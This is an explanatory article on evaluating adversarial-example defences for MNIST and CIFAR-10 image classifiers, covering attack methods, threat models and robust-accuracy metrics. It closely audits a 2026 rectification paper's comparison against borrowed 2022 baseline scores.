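# How to compare a new adversarial defence fairly with earlier ones on the same MNIST and CIFAR-10 classifiers

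## Attacks, defences and what a fair comparison measures

An adversarial defence is a method that helps an image classifier give the right answer on images that someone has altered to make it fail. Papers usually support a new defence with a table showing that it scores higher than an earlier one on the same datasets and nominally the same classifier. Many of these tables use MNIST and CIFAR-10, two collections of small images. Such claims have a poor record. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) wrote that other researchers quickly find most defence papers to be wrong. Judging a comparison requires some vocabulary and a precise idea of the number it is supposed to estimate.

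### Norms and budgets

Write $x$ for an image, as a list of pixel values scaled to lie between 0 and 1, $y$ for its true label and $C$ for the classifier. An adversarial example is an image

$$x' = x + \delta, \qquad C(x') \neq y, \qquad \|\delta\|_p \le \varepsilon .$$

Here $\delta$ is the perturbation and $\varepsilon$ is the perturbation budget, the largest change an attacker may make. Papers differ on the middle condition. Some require only that $C(x')$ differ from $C(x)$, and many require that the classifier got $x$ right. Carlini and colleagues mention this only in a footnote, but it affects scores, because an image that the classifier already got wrong can count as a success for the attacker without any perturbation under one definition but not under another.

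The subscript $p$ indicates how to measure the change. Carlini and Wagner (2016) use the three usual norms in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*. $L_0$ counts the pixels that differ, $L_2$ is Euclidean distance, and $L_\infty$ is the largest change to any single value. An $L_\infty$ budget of 8/255 lets the attacker shift every value in the image by up to 8 brightness levels out of 255. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so a perturbation within that budget can have an $L_2$ length of up to $\tfrac{8}{255}\sqrt{3072} \approx 1.74$. A defence that holds at an $L_2$ budget of 0.5 may well fail against such a perturbation, so a table that gives a budget without its norm is of little use for comparing defences.

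None of these norms matches human perception. Carlini and colleagues call norm-bounded attacks a highly limited model of real threats, but defend their use, arguing that a system that fails against them will almost certainly fail under realistic conditions too.

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) uses only a linear model to explain why such small changes can have such a large effect. If a unit computes $w^\top x$, the perturbation shifts its output by $w^\top \delta$. Setting $\delta = \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(w)$ makes every term of that sum positive, so the output rises by $\varepsilon m n$, where $n$ is the number of inputs and $m$ is the average size of a weight. The effect therefore grows with $n$, while the $L_\infty$ size of the change stays at $\varepsilon$. Random noise of the same size mostly cancels out. Goodfellow and colleagues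 trained networks on such noise as a control, and those networks still misclassified 86% to 90% of adversarial images.

### Threat models

A threat model states what the attacker is assumed to know, want and be allowed to change. The budget covers the last of these.

A white-box attacker knows the model's architecture, parameters and gradients. A black-box attacker can only submit images and see the output, which may be a score for every class or only the top label. *Adversarial Machine Learning in Image Classification* (Machado, Silva and Goldschmidt, 2020) adds a grey-box attacker, who knows the classifier but nothing about the defence. Many published evaluations amount to this grey-box case because they use a static attack, which computes adversarial images against the undefended base classifier and then shows them to the defence. An adaptive attack targets the complete defended system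 and exploits how it works. Carlini and colleagues regard resistance to an attacker who is unaware of the defence as a bare minimum that supports no further claim. They follow Kerckhoffs' principle from cryptography and assume that the attacker knows the algorithm. A defence may still draw fresh random numbers for each image, provided the attacker knows their distribution.

The attacker's goal is either untargeted (any wrong label will do) or targeted (the label must be a chosen class $t$). Untargeted attacks succeed more easily. Carlini and Wagner point out that one can build an untargeted attack by running a targeted attack towards each wrong class and keeping the result closest to the original image. A classifier that mislabels almost every image under an untargeted attack can still have respectable accuracy against attacks aimed at one random class, so the scores of two methods are comparable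 only if the attacks had the same goal.

### The attacks that recur

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), from Goodfellow and colleagues, carries the linear argument over to a neural network. It takes one step of size $\varepsilon$ in the direction that raises the loss $L$, the quantity that training minimises:

$$x' = x + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big),$$

with $\theta$ the network's parameters. The targeted version puts $t$ in place of $y$ and subtracts the step; *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) prints the two side by side. The sign deserves a check in any re-implementation, because the survey by Machado and colleagues prints the minus sign together with the image's own class. Code that followed that formula would make images easier to classify and report splendid robustness. With the right sign and $\varepsilon = 0.25$,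 FGSM drove a maxout network (a type of neural network) to 89.4% error on MNIST.

Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) introduced the basic iterative method (BIM) in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*. It repeats small FGSM steps and clips the result back into the budget after each one. They used steps of one brightness level and $\min(\varepsilon + 4,\ 1.25\varepsilon)$ iterations, which is ten for a budget of $\varepsilon = 8$.

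Projected gradient descent (PGD) is nearly the same procedure, started from a random point inside the budget. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, ran it from 100,000 random starts on each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. They conjectured that no attack that relies only on gradients would do much better than PGD. Their evidence comes from ordinary and adversarially trained networks, though, and may not apply to a classifier with an image-cleaning step in front of it, whose gradients may be missing or misleading.

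Other attacks look for the smallest perturbation that works. DeepFool pretends that the network is linear, steps towards the nearest class boundary under that assumption, and repeats until the label changes. The Carlini-Wagner attack (CW) solves

$$\min_\delta\ \|\delta\|_p + c \cdot \max\Big(\max_{i \neq t} Z(x+\delta)_i - Z(x+\delta)_t,\ -\kappa\Big),$$

where $Z$ holds the network's raw class scores. A binary search sets $c$, which trades the size of the change against success. The constant $\kappa$ sets how confidently wrong the result must be; at $\kappa = 0$ the image ends up barely across the boundary. The Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA) works in $L_0$: it uses gradients to rank pixels by their influence on the target class and changes the most influential ones, a few at a time.

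*Rectifying Adversarial Examples Using Their Vulnerabilities* (Morimoto, Morita and Ono, 2026) uses both of the last two attacks, which are black-box. LocalSearch relies on the class probabilities. It tries many copies of the image with a few pixels changed, keeps the copy that gives the original label the lowest probability, and repeats the process from that copy. HopSkipJump needs only the predicted labels. It starts from an image that the classifier already gets wrong, estimates the direction of the decision boundary from random probes, and moves back towards the original by binary search.

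FGSM, BIM and PGD perturb an image within a fixed limit, while DeepFool, CW and HopSkipJump search for the smallest perturbation that crosses the decision boundary. The difference matters for any method that tries to recover the original label, since an image just past the boundary needs only a small change to move back across it.

### MNIST and CIFAR-10

MNIST contains greyscale images of handwritten digits, 0 to 9, each 28 × 28 pixels (784 values). CIFAR-10 contains colour photographs of 32 × 32 pixels in ten classes: aeroplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck. Each dataset has a standard test set of 10,000 images.

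Perturbation budgets for MNIST and CIFAR-10 are not interchangeable. Goodfellow and colleagues note that MNIST pixels are essentially ink or no ink, so people can easily read the digits after changes that would badly damage a photograph. The units can also differ. Their paper attacks CIFAR-10 at $\varepsilon = 0.1$, but on preprocessed images whose values have a standard deviation of about 0.5, so 0.1 is not a tenth of the brightness range.

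### Four kinds of defence

Adversarial training changes the network itself by putting attacked images into its training. Mądry and colleagues wrote this as a problem with two levels,

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big],$$

in which the inner maximisation is the attack and the outer minimisation is the training. In 2017 they reported accuracy under their strongest white-box attacks of more than 89% on MNIST and 46% on CIFAR-10. The usual price is more computation and some loss of accuracy on clean images.

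Purification alters every input before classification and leaves the classifier unchanged. It can use JPEG compression or an autoencoder, which is a network that learns to reproduce clean images. The process also degrades some clean images.

A detector decides whether an input has been attacked and normally rejects it if so. Rectification goes further and estimates the label the image had before the attack. Some defences combine the two. MagNet, which Machado and colleagues describe, first rejects images that look far from normal, then passes the rest through an autoencoder to move them back towards their correct class.

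Morimoto and colleagues use a stop sign to explain why a defence needs to output a label. A car that detects tampering and discards the image does not stop where it should. A car that brakes at every detected attack will also brake at a doctored speed-limit sign, which is also dangerous. Carlini and colleagues doubt that anyone has much financial reason to attack road signs, but the argument does not really depend on that motive. It applies wherever a system must act on the image at once and no person can take over the rejected cases, unlike in a post office, where staff can put an unreadable envelope aside.

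### The quantity to estimate

Suppose that the goal is the correct label, so that a rejection counts as a failure. Let $f$ be the base classifier and $D(f)$ the complete system that results from adding defence $D$ to it. The robust accuracy of that system on $n$ test images is

$$R(D, f) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ \min_{\|\delta\|_p \le \varepsilon} \mathbf{1}\big[D(f)(x_i + \delta) = y_i\big],$$

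where the indicator $\mathbf{1}$ is 1 for a correct label and 0 otherwise. An image counts only if no allowed perturbation makes the system fail. A fair comparison estimates

$$\Delta = R(D_{\text{new}}, f) - R(D_{\text{old}}, f),$$

with one $f$, one set of images and one threat model. The minimum sits inside each term, so each defence faces the worst perturbation for that defence. Giving both of them the same file of attacked images estimates something else. (Adversarial training fits the formula awkwardly because it replaces the weights of $f$; there, "the same classifier" can only mean the same architecture and the same training data.)

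Nobody can compute the minimum exactly for a realistic network. An evaluator runs an attack, the attack misses some perturbations that would have worked, and the measured accuracy $\hat R$ comes out at or above the true one. Call the excess $g$. The measured difference is then

$$\hat\Delta = \Delta + g_{\text{new}} - g_{\text{old}} .$$

Each score is an upper bound on a defence's true robustness, so the difference between two scores can be larger or smaller than the true difference. Suppose two defences each withstand every possible attack on 40% of images. If the attack used in the comparison finds every weakness in the old defence but misses weaknesses affecting 15% of images in the new one, the old defence scores 40% and the new one 55%.

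Errors of this kind can be very large. Defensive distillation, a defence that retrains a network on its own softened outputs, cut the success rate of existing attacks from 95% to 0.5%. Carlini and Wagner then attacked distilled networks with new methods and succeeded on every image.

### Differences that neither defence earned

Weak attacks are one of six things that can separate two scores when neither defence is better.

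- The classifier may differ behind a shared name. Carlini and Wagner kept the architecture and training recipe of the distillation work on purpose, which gave them 80% accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images when the best networks reached 95%. A rival tested on one of those networks would have started 15 points ahead.

- Two papers may use different test images. If two methods are each right 90% of the time and each gets its own random 1,000 images, chance alone will often put them a point or two apart. Hand-picked images, such as only those on which an attack succeeded, can do much more.

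- Scores with similar names can have different denominators. The rectification rate is the share of successfully attacked images whose original label the method recovers. Take a classifier that is right on 80% of clean images, an attack that beats it on all of those, and a rectifier that recovers 95% of them. The rectification rate is 95%, and accuracy over all images under that attack is 76%.

- Tuning helps whichever method gets it. Goodfellow and colleagues first brought their MNIST error on clean images down to 0.84% with adversarial training. A larger network, a better stopping rule and retraining on the full training set then took the same method to an average of 0.782%. Four of the five final runs gave 0.77% and the fifth 0.83%, so the random seed alone could move the result by about as much as all that work.

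- The attack may suit one defence better than the other. After adversarial training, the maxout network of Goodfellow and colleagues misclassified 17.9% of FGSM images computed on the network itself, but 19.6% of those computed on the original, undefended one. An attacker with full access should never do worse than one who borrows images from another model. The 17.9% therefore understates the weakness, and an evaluation that stopped there would have flattered the defence.

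- The earlier method's numbers may come straight out of its own paper, and then every other item on this list can come along with them unseen. Morimoto and colleagues took their main baseline's figures this way, from a 2022 paper, and acknowledge that the test samples and the classifier's weights differ.

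## A published comparison, read line by line

Those borrowed figures first appeared in *Rectifying adversarial inputs using XAI techniques* by Kao, Chen and colleagues (2022). XAI stands for explainable artificial intelligence, a family of techniques for showing what a model's output depends on. Both papers propose a rectifier, assume that a detector has already identified the attacked images, and use static attacks on a simple convolutional network. When Morimoto and colleagues compared the results in January 2026, their own method did better in every column, by up to 41 percentage points. To judge how much of that gap is due to the new method, readers need to know something about both methods and where each number came from.

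### Blurring the pixels behind the wrong label

Kao and colleagues adapted a technique called iGOS (integrated gradients optimised saliency). Qi, Khorram and Li had introduced it in *Visualizing Deep Networks by Optimizing with Integrated Gradients* (2019) to draw heatmaps of the pixels that matter most to a classifier's answer. It searches for a mask $M$, a grid of numbers between 0 and 1 of the same shape as the image. Where the mask is 1, the pixel stays as it is. Where it is 0, a blurred copy of the image takes over, and values in between mix the two. The search solves

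$$\min_{0 \le M \le 1}\ f_c\big(x \odot M + \tilde{x} \odot (1-M)\big) + \lambda_1 \|1-M\|_1 + \lambda_2\,\mathrm{TV}(M),$$

where $f_c$ is the network's score for class $c$, $\tilde{x}$ is the blurred copy and $\odot$ means multiplication pixel by pixel. The first term rewards a mask that makes the score for $c$ collapse. The $\lambda_1$ penalty keeps as much of the original image as possible, and the total variation penalty $\mathrm{TV}$ keeps the mask smooth. Plain gradient descent on this objective can stall in a poor local optimum, so iGOS adds up gradients at points along the straight line between the image and its blurred copy, which should point more reliably towards a good mask.

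To turn this into a defence, take $c$ to be the label that the classifier currently gives the attacked image $x_a$, in other words the wrong one. The procedure is then:

1. Drop both penalties. Kao and colleagues found that they made the selected region too smooth and too small, when the aim was to pick out individual pixels.
2. Optimise the mask for $x_a$, using the fall in the label's probability to decide when to stop.
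3. Blur the whole attacked image to get $x_b$, and blend the two as $x_a \odot M + x_b \odot (1-M)$.
4. Classify the blend and take the answer as the original label.

A variant compresses the image with JPEG beforehand, to strip out some of the high-frequency noise.

The stopping rule matters because, without the penalties, nothing in the objective stops the mask from going to zero everywhere, which blurs the full image. *From Heatmaps to Structural Explanations of Image Classifiers* (2021), a later account by the developers of iGOS, notes that the baseline image (here the blurred copy) is already close to the best possible solution for the class score. Kao and colleagues tested full-image blur as a baseline, and it recovered only 27.9% of their CIFAR-10 images attacked with FGSM under $L_\infty$. They observe that too many iterations destroy features of the original image and too few weaken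 the defence, but they do not report their threshold, so anyone re-implementing the method would have to find one.

### Attacking the image a second time

Morimoto and colleagues make no attempt to find the guilty pixels. They treat the adversarial example as an image to attack. Write $y_a$ for its current, wrong label. In the FGSM version the update is

$$x'_a = x_a + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_{x_a} L(\theta, x_a, y_a)\big),$$

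which is ordinary FGSM with the wrong label where the true one used to be. The step raises the loss for the wrong label and so pushes the image away from it. The method computes the gradient once, then raises $\varepsilon$ little by little until the classifier changes its answer. The new answer is the estimate of the original label. (The loop condition in the printed pseudocode appears to be the wrong way round, since it would keep the loop running after the label had changed. The prose has it right.)

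Two other versions use BIM and DeepFool in place of FGSM. None of the three needs training or the true label.

Why should the new label be the right one, and not some third class? Morimoto and colleagues start from an attack that finds the smallest successful perturbation $\delta^*$, as DeepFool and CW try to. That perturbation ends barely outside the region of the original class. Undoing a small fraction $\mu$ of it therefore restores the old label:

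$$C\big(x + (1-\mu)\,\delta^*\big) = C(x).$$

A second attack starts from $x + \delta^*$ and looks for the smallest further perturbation that changes the label. This perturbation should be roughly $-\mu\delta^*$, a tiny step back toward $x$.

The defender knows neither $x$ nor $\delta^*$ and has to get the direction from a gradient, which takes stronger assumptions. The adversarial example must lie very close to the boundary of the original class. Every class other than the original and the current one must have a low score, so that the problem is nearly binary. And the model must behave like a linear one with a binary cross-entropy loss. Under those conditions

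$$-\delta^* = \lambda\,\nabla L\big(\theta,\ x+\delta^*,\ C(x+\delta^*)\big), \qquad \lambda > 0,$$

so the gradient points straight back. (Strictly this holds for $L_2$ attacks. A minimal $L_\infty$ attack on a linear model moves along the sign of the gradient, but the FGSM update takes the sign anyway.)

The method depends mostly on the near-binary assumption. If there were only two classes, any change of label would correct a misclassified image, but with ten there are eight other wrong labels, so the method works only if the nearest way out of the wrong region leads into the right one. That is plausible when the image has only just left the right region, but much less plausible after a targeted attack towards an unlikely class, where success rates do fall.

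The measurements support the idea that the boundary is nearby more clearly than the idea that the re-attack retraces the original attack. On CIFAR-10, CW perturbations had an average $L_2$ length of 0.157, and the FGSM re-attack needed a length of 0.0028 to change the label again. For images made with FGSM, the lengths were 1.139 and 0.0061. A sign step changes every value by the same amount, so a length of 0.0028 over 3,072 values means a change of about 0.00005 to each, roughly an eightieth of one brightness level. Saving such an image as an 8-bit file would change most of its values by more than that, although in no particular direction.

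Morimoto and colleagues also measured the cosine similarity between the re-attack and the exact reverse of the original perturbation (1 for a perfect reversal, 0 for a right angle). For the FGSM re-attack on CIFAR-10 it was 0.834 against BIM, 0.568 against CW and 0.448 against FGSM, all high for vectors with thousands of components. Against LocalSearch, a black-box attack that makes large changes to a few pixels, it was 0.001. The re-attack was not reversing the original perturbation there, yet it still recovered the right label for 91.1% of the images. They suggest that an image can lie in a bulge of the wrong region that protrudes into the right one, so that a step at right angles to the original perturbation still leads back. This seems reasonable, but it differs from the linear explanation and depends on the shape of the boundary in ways that nobody has derived.

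### The table

Experiment 2a in the 2026 paper compares iGOS with four image transformations under four untargeted attacks on MNIST and CIFAR-10. The transformations are a denoising autoencoder, JPEG compression, Gaussian blur of the full image, and blacking out random pixels. Each entry is the fraction of attacked images whose original label the method recovered.

| Dataset | Method | FGSM, $L_\infty$ | BIM, $L_2$ | BIM, $L_\infty$ | CW, $L_2$ | Who ran it |
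|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Denoising autoencoder | 0.500 | 0.760 | 0.581 | 0.621 | Kao and colleagues |
| MNIST | JPEG compression | 0.037 | 0.111 | 0.095 | 0.000 | Kao and colleagues |
| MNIST | Full-image blur | 0.389 | 0.616 | 0.459 | 0.389 | Kao and colleagues |
| MNIST | Random pixel replacement | 0.280 | 0.320 | 0.280 | 0.260 | Kao and colleagues |
| MNIST | iGOS, better variant | 0.889 | 0.949 | 0.905 | 0.972 | Kao and colleagues |
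| MNIST | Re-attack with FGSM | 0.999 | 0.996 | 0.999 | 1.000 | Morimoto and colleagues |
| CIFAR-10 | Denoising autoencoder | 0.455 | 0.446 | 0.617 | 0.731 | Kao and colleagues |
| CIFAR-10 | JPEG compression | 0.093 | 0.000 | 0.051 | 0.404 | Kao and colleagues |
| CIFAR-10 | Full-image blur | 0.279 | 0.271 | 0.322 | 0.277 | Kao and colleagues |
| CIFAR-10 | Random pixel replacement | 0.190 | 0.120 | 0.180 | 0.250 | Kao and colleagues |
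| CIFAR-10 | iGOS, better variant | 0.581 | 0.616 | 0.729 | 0.936 | Kao and colleagues |
| CIFAR-10 | Re-attack with FGSM | 0.990 | 0.997 | 1.000 | 1.000 | Morimoto and colleagues |

The BIM and DeepFool versions of the re-attack score within 0.6 points of the FGSM version in every case. On CIFAR-10, the re-attack scores 40.9 points higher than iGOS under FGSM (0.990 against 0.581) and 6.4 points higher under CW (1.000 against 0.936).

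The last column is an addition to the original table, which lists all the methods together. Ten of these twelve rows come from the 2022 paper, but readers learn this only from the accompanying text and a footnote. Morimoto and colleagues ran only their own method for this table, though they also ran a separate comparison with a random-noise method.

### Tracing the older rows

All the copied numbers match the 2022 table, so there is no transcription error to find. The iGOS rows do involve a choice, because Kao and colleagues report the method both with and without JPEG compression. Morimoto and colleagues took the better result in each column. On MNIST that gives the JPEG variant throughout, with a tie under BIM $L_\infty$. On CIFAR-10 the result is a mixture:

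- Without JPEG, iGOS scored 0.581, 0.616, 0.712 and 0.872.
- With JPEG, it scored 0.512, 0.576, 0.729 and 0.936.

The published row takes its first two entries from the plain variant and its last two from the JPEG variant. Nobody ran a single method that gives all four results, and doing so would require knowing which attack had produced each image. This selection favours the older method by up to 6.9 points, so the gap between it and the new defence cannot be due to choosing the older method's weaker results.

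The choice of columns also looks harmless. The comparison uses four of the seven attack columns in the 2022 table, leaving out FGSM under $L_2$ and PGD under both norms. The omitted FGSM column has the lowest iGOS scores on CIFAR-10 (0.470 at best), so including it would have made the older method look worse.

For random pixel replacement, Kao and colleagues gave a range around each score. Under CW on MNIST, the score was 0.26, plus 0.14 or minus 0.09. The 2026 table lists it as 0.260, with an extra decimal place and no range.

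### What matched and what did not

The datasets match, and the classifier appears to match from its description. Morimoto and colleagues built theirs to follow the 2022 paper, where it appears as a "Simple CNN". They also configured the attacks to follow that paper, but it gives only each attack's name and norm, without budgets, step sizes or iteration counts.

The weights and the test images do not match. Kao and colleagues had written that they planned to release their code, model and data. In the footnote to their table, Morimoto and colleagues say they aligned the conditions as closely as they could, but exact replication was infeasible because details such as the samples and model weights were undisclosed. They ask readers to take differences in samples and training into account. This warning is fair and reasonably prominent, but it does not mention the attack settings, which may matter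 more than either of those differences.

Morimoto and colleagues generated their attacks with Foolbox, a Python library that Rauber, Brendel and Bethge (2017) built around finding the smallest perturbation that fools a model. Its FGSM searches for the smallest step that changes the label, instead of taking one step of a fixed size as the textbook version does. According to the library's documentation page *Gradient-based attacks*, BIM works similarly by default, using a binary search to adjust the budget and the step size, and the listed budget of 0.3 is only the starting point. With these settings, even FGSM and BIM leave an image just across the boundary, as the re-attack argument requires.

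The comparison with iGOS almost certainly used such images. Morimoto and colleagues had tested the re-attack at Foolbox's default settings in an earlier experiment, and three of the comparison's four columns (FGSM, BIM under $L_\infty$, and CW) repeat attacks from that experiment. Those columns contain 18 scores, covering two datasets and three versions of the re-attack, and 17 of them match the earlier experiment to three decimal places. The exception is 0.990 against 0.992.

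We don't know whether Kao and colleagues also used minimal perturbations. If their FGSM took a fixed step, many of their images would have landed well past the boundary, and iGOS would have faced a harder test. Their JPEG results are only weak evidence that the FGSM and BIM images lay further past the boundary than the CW images. Compression disturbs the whole image, so it should return many images to the correct class if they lie just past the boundary. On CIFAR-10 it recovered 40.4% of the CW images, but only 9.3% of the FGSM images and none of the BIM images under $L_2$. However, it also recovered none of the CW images on MNIST, which this explanation does not account for.

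### Scores, patterns and the CW column

The re-attack's own rows are direct measurements. On the paper's classifiers, it recovers nearly every image that these attacks leave just across the decision boundary, provided that something has already flagged the image as adversarial. Given a clean image, it would create a new adversarial example. The rows are harder to compare with each other.

Morimoto and colleagues argue that their lead over the four image transformations is large enough to outweigh minor variations in the setup. This is less safe than it sounds, because crude disturbances can work very well on images that sit on a boundary. A majority vote over copies with random noise, which the team ran on its own images, recovered up to 99.9% of the CW images on MNIST. The borrowed score for full-image blur under the same attack is 38.9%. Blur differs from noise and might have done badly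 on the 2026 images as well, but the borrowed score cannot show whether it would have.

They were more careful with iGOS. Because the test samples differed, they compared how much each method's success varied across attacks rather than relying on absolute scores. On CIFAR-10, the iGOS row ranges from 0.581 to 0.936, a spread of 35.5 points, while the re-attack stays between 0.990 and 1.000. They concluded that the re-attack is more stable.

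Comparing scores within a row is sensible because it removes any difference that is about the same under every attack, as there would be if the 2022 classifier or images were simply harder. It cannot remove a difference that varies with the attack, such as how far the images lie past the boundary. If the 2022 FGSM images lay deep in the wrong region while the CW images lay at its edge, part of the iGOS spread reflects the images and would have appeared with many other rectifiers. The images in the re-attack did not vary in this way, because Foolbox had brought them all to the edge. A row of scores near 1.000 also has very little room to vary.

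Morimoto and colleagues come close to this point. They suggest that iGOS does worse under FGSM and BIM because those attacks make larger perturbations, which can leave an image further from the boundary than CW does, and they cite the perturbation sizes from their own experiment. But those sizes measure the distance from the original image. The re-attack lengths estimate the distance back across the boundary, which was tiny for FGSM too on their CIFAR-10 images. So their explanation may well be right about the 2022 images, but in that case the two methods were given different tests. They also blame erroneous interpretation, meaning that the explanation technique picked out the wrong pixels. Kao and colleagues reported such errors on CIFAR-10 for Grad-CAM, another explanation technique they tried, but not for iGOS.

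The two sets of images should be most alike under CW, because that attack is designed to minimise the perturbation, whichever library runs it. The weights, the original images and settings such as the confidence constant $\kappa$ could still differ. The re-attack's lead on each dataset is smallest in the CW column, at 6.4 points on CIFAR-10 and 2.8 on MNIST.

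## Making sure the classifier really is the same

Morimoto and colleagues rebuilt the 2022 classifiers from a published description, so the two rectifiers in their table protect different networks with the same name. What two papers share can range from only a dataset to the exact file of trained weights, and each additional thing they share rules out one explanation for a gap between their scores.

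| What two papers share | What can still differ | How it shows |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset | The whole network | Clean accuracy, often by several points |
| Architecture | Training method, training data | Accuracy under attack before any defence |
| Training recipe | Random starting weights, order of the training images | Hardly at all in clean accuracy; different mistakes on individual images |
| Weights | Input scaling, software | Wrong scaling can ruin clean accuracy or change what a budget means |
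| Weights, preprocessing and scaling | Software versions | A handful of images |

Papers that use the same dataset may use very different classifiers. On clean CIFAR-10 images, the simple convolutional network of Kao and colleagues is 82.6% accurate. The ResNet (a deep network with shortcuts between layers) in Carlini and Wagner's *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* reached 91.5%, and the wide ResNet in Dou, Gao and colleagues' *AMRM-Pure* (2026) reached 96.75%.

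Networks with the same architecture and similar clean accuracy can differ greatly under attack. In *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) compared an ordinary and an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network of the same design on 100 images that both classified correctly. The accuracies they report imply that perturbations of $L_2$ length 0.25 fooled the ordinary network on 98 images and the adversarially trained one on 12. Switching between two ordinary architectures barely changed the distance to the decision boundary. They conclude that training method matters much more than architecture or test accuracy. An architecture's name also omits some details of the network. For their curvature measurements, they changed the activation function, the simple nonlinear step inside each layer, and accuracy hardly moved, so a reader could not detect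 the change from the name "ResNet-50" or the accuracy.

Even when the weights are identical, differences in input scaling can make a comparison unfair. Many training scripts subtract the mean from the pixel values and divide by their standard deviation. If the standard deviation is 0.25 and the attack code applies a budget of 8/255 after this step, the attacker can change the original pixel values by only 2/255, and the defence looks stronger than it is.

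Once the weights and the scaling match, any remaining differences are usually small. *RobustBench* (2020), a standardised benchmark of defences, reports that using different versions of two software libraries changed one ImageNet model's clean accuracy by up to 0.16 percentage points, or eight of 5,000 images.

### What a recipe leaves open

Kao and colleagues gave more detail about their classifiers than about their attacks. They trained both classifiers with the Adam optimiser in batches of 128 images. The MNIST network ran for 99 epochs (passes through the training data) at a learning rate of $10^{-4}$ and reached 99.5% test accuracy. The CIFAR-10 network ran for 39 epochs at $10^{-2}$. They did not list the layers, the random seed or the input scaling, so anyone re-implementing the classifiers must guess them.

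Even if the guesses about layers and scaling are right, two runs with different seeds start from different random weights and process the images in a different order, so they end up with different decision boundaries. Test accuracy is a poor way to detect this, because it measures only how many images are on the right side of the boundary, not which ones or how far they are from it. Two classifiers with 82.6% accuracy each get 1,740 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images wrong, so they could disagree on as many as 3,480 images.

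*Protecting Neural Networks with Hierarchical Random Switching* (2019) plots the adversarial examples that one attack found on a group of networks with the same architecture, the same training process and similar accuracy. The examples are scattered widely around the clean image, but each plot covers only two randomly chosen input dimensions, so this is suggestive evidence at best of how much such networks differ. Carlini and Wagner provide a firmer number, finding that on CIFAR-10 an adversarial example needs about four times the distortion if it also has to work on a second network. An image barely across one network's decision boundary may therefore not be adversarial for a retrained copy.

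The distance to the boundary seems to vary less than the boundary's position. Paiton and colleagues trained ordinary and adversarially trained MNIST networks with five seeds each, and found that the distance varied less between seeds for the same image than between images for the same seed. They therefore trained only one network of each kind on CIFAR-10, so the variation between seeds there is unmeasured.

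In *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, Le and Cao (2026) trained ten small ResNets on MNIST that differed only in their seed, and stopped each one once its test accuracy reached 99.4%. The standard deviation of accuracy was 0.057 percentage points. They then ran a verifier, a program that tries to prove that no perturbation within a budget can change the label, on 100 images per network. With an $L_\infty$ budget of 0.007, the verifier succeeded for 54.3% of images on average, with a standard deviation of 28.9 percentage points across networks. They also surveyed 11 papers that claim improvements in this kind of robustness. The largest improvement was 9.85 percentage points, and none of the papers reported a confidence interval.

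Much of the 28.9-point spread probably comes from how easy each network is to analyse, rather than how robust it is to attack. The verifier had five minutes per image, and a timeout counted as a failure even if the image was safe. Changing each of MNIST's 784 pixels by 0.007 gives an $L_2$ length of about 0.2, whereas CW needed 1.4 on average against the MNIST classifier of Morimoto and colleagues. If the ten ResNets are at all similar to that classifier, most of the images without a proof were probably safe.

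The spread was widest at the budget where the average was near one half, and it shrank to 22.3 points at 0.006 and 20.5 at 0.008. This pattern probably does carry over to attacks, because small shifts of the boundary change an accuracy score most when many images lie close to the limit of the budget. Results at a single budget are therefore a weak basis for comparing defences on two separately trained networks.

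### Why rectifiers are especially sensitive

A purifier or an adversarially trained network has to keep an image out of the wrong class's region, whereas a rectifier has to move back an image that is already there. The distance to the correct region and the neighbouring classes therefore matter more for a rectifier, and both depend on the classifier as well as on the attack.

The targeted attacks of Morimoto and colleagues show how strong the effect can be, because the classifier stays fixed and only the target class changes. They aimed at the classifier's second to fifth most likely labels and then re-attacked with FGSM. On CIFAR-10:

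| Original attack | Target label | Average $L_2$ length of the attack | Rectification rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| CW | Second | 0.161 | 0.997 |
| CW | Fifth | 0.268 | 0.877 |
| FGSM | Second | 1.064 | 0.957 |
| FGSM | Third | 6.075 | 0.270 |
| FGSM | Fifth | 9.179 | 0.122 |

CW stops just inside the target region whichever class is targeted, so its drop probably comes from the neighbouring classes rather than from distance past the boundary. FGSM moves along a single line and can vary only the length of its step, so it often has to go much further to reach an unlikely class. The re-attack is then unlikely to succeed.

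Morimoto and colleagues suggest that these failures happen because another class lies between the wrong region and the right one, or because the gradient points the wrong way. They illustrate both with t-SNE, a technique for plotting high-dimensional data in two dimensions. The explanation is plausible, but the plots support it only weakly. Paiton and colleagues point out that two-dimensional projections distort distances, so a class that appears to lie between two others in a plot may not do so in the full space.

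They measured the neighbours directly instead, by finding up to 50 directions in which the boundary is close to an image and recording which wrong class lies across it. They summarised the result as an entropy score, which is higher when the wrong classes are more evenly mixed. For cats, adversarial training raised the score from 1.56 to 1.97 on a ResNet-50 but lowered it from 1.53 to 1.41 on a larger network. Each figure comes from about ten images and a single trained network, so some of the difference may be noise. Still, these results are a reason not to assume that a cat has the same neighbours on every CIFAR-10 classifier.

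The 2022 method also depends on the network, because it uses a saliency map to decide which pixels to blur. Kao and colleagues note that the same image produces different saliency maps on different models.

### The networks that papers share

In early work, researchers often reused a classifier by copying its description, as in the 2016 attack on defensive distillation. A year later, Carlini and Wagner used a standard convolutional network with 99.4% accuracy on MNIST. For CIFAR-10, they used the ResNet architecture and training procedure from one of the papers they were testing. This keeps the architecture and training procedure the same, but not the weights.

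Recent purification papers mostly use two much larger networks on CIFAR-10. WRN-28-10 is a wide ResNet with 28 layers, ten times as wide as the basic design, and WRN-70-16 has 70 layers and is sixteen times as wide. Researchers sometimes compare results from the two in one table. Dou and colleagues test their purifiers on WRN-28-10 in their main CIFAR-10 table, but the scores for four of the seven earlier methods in that table come from WRN-70-16.

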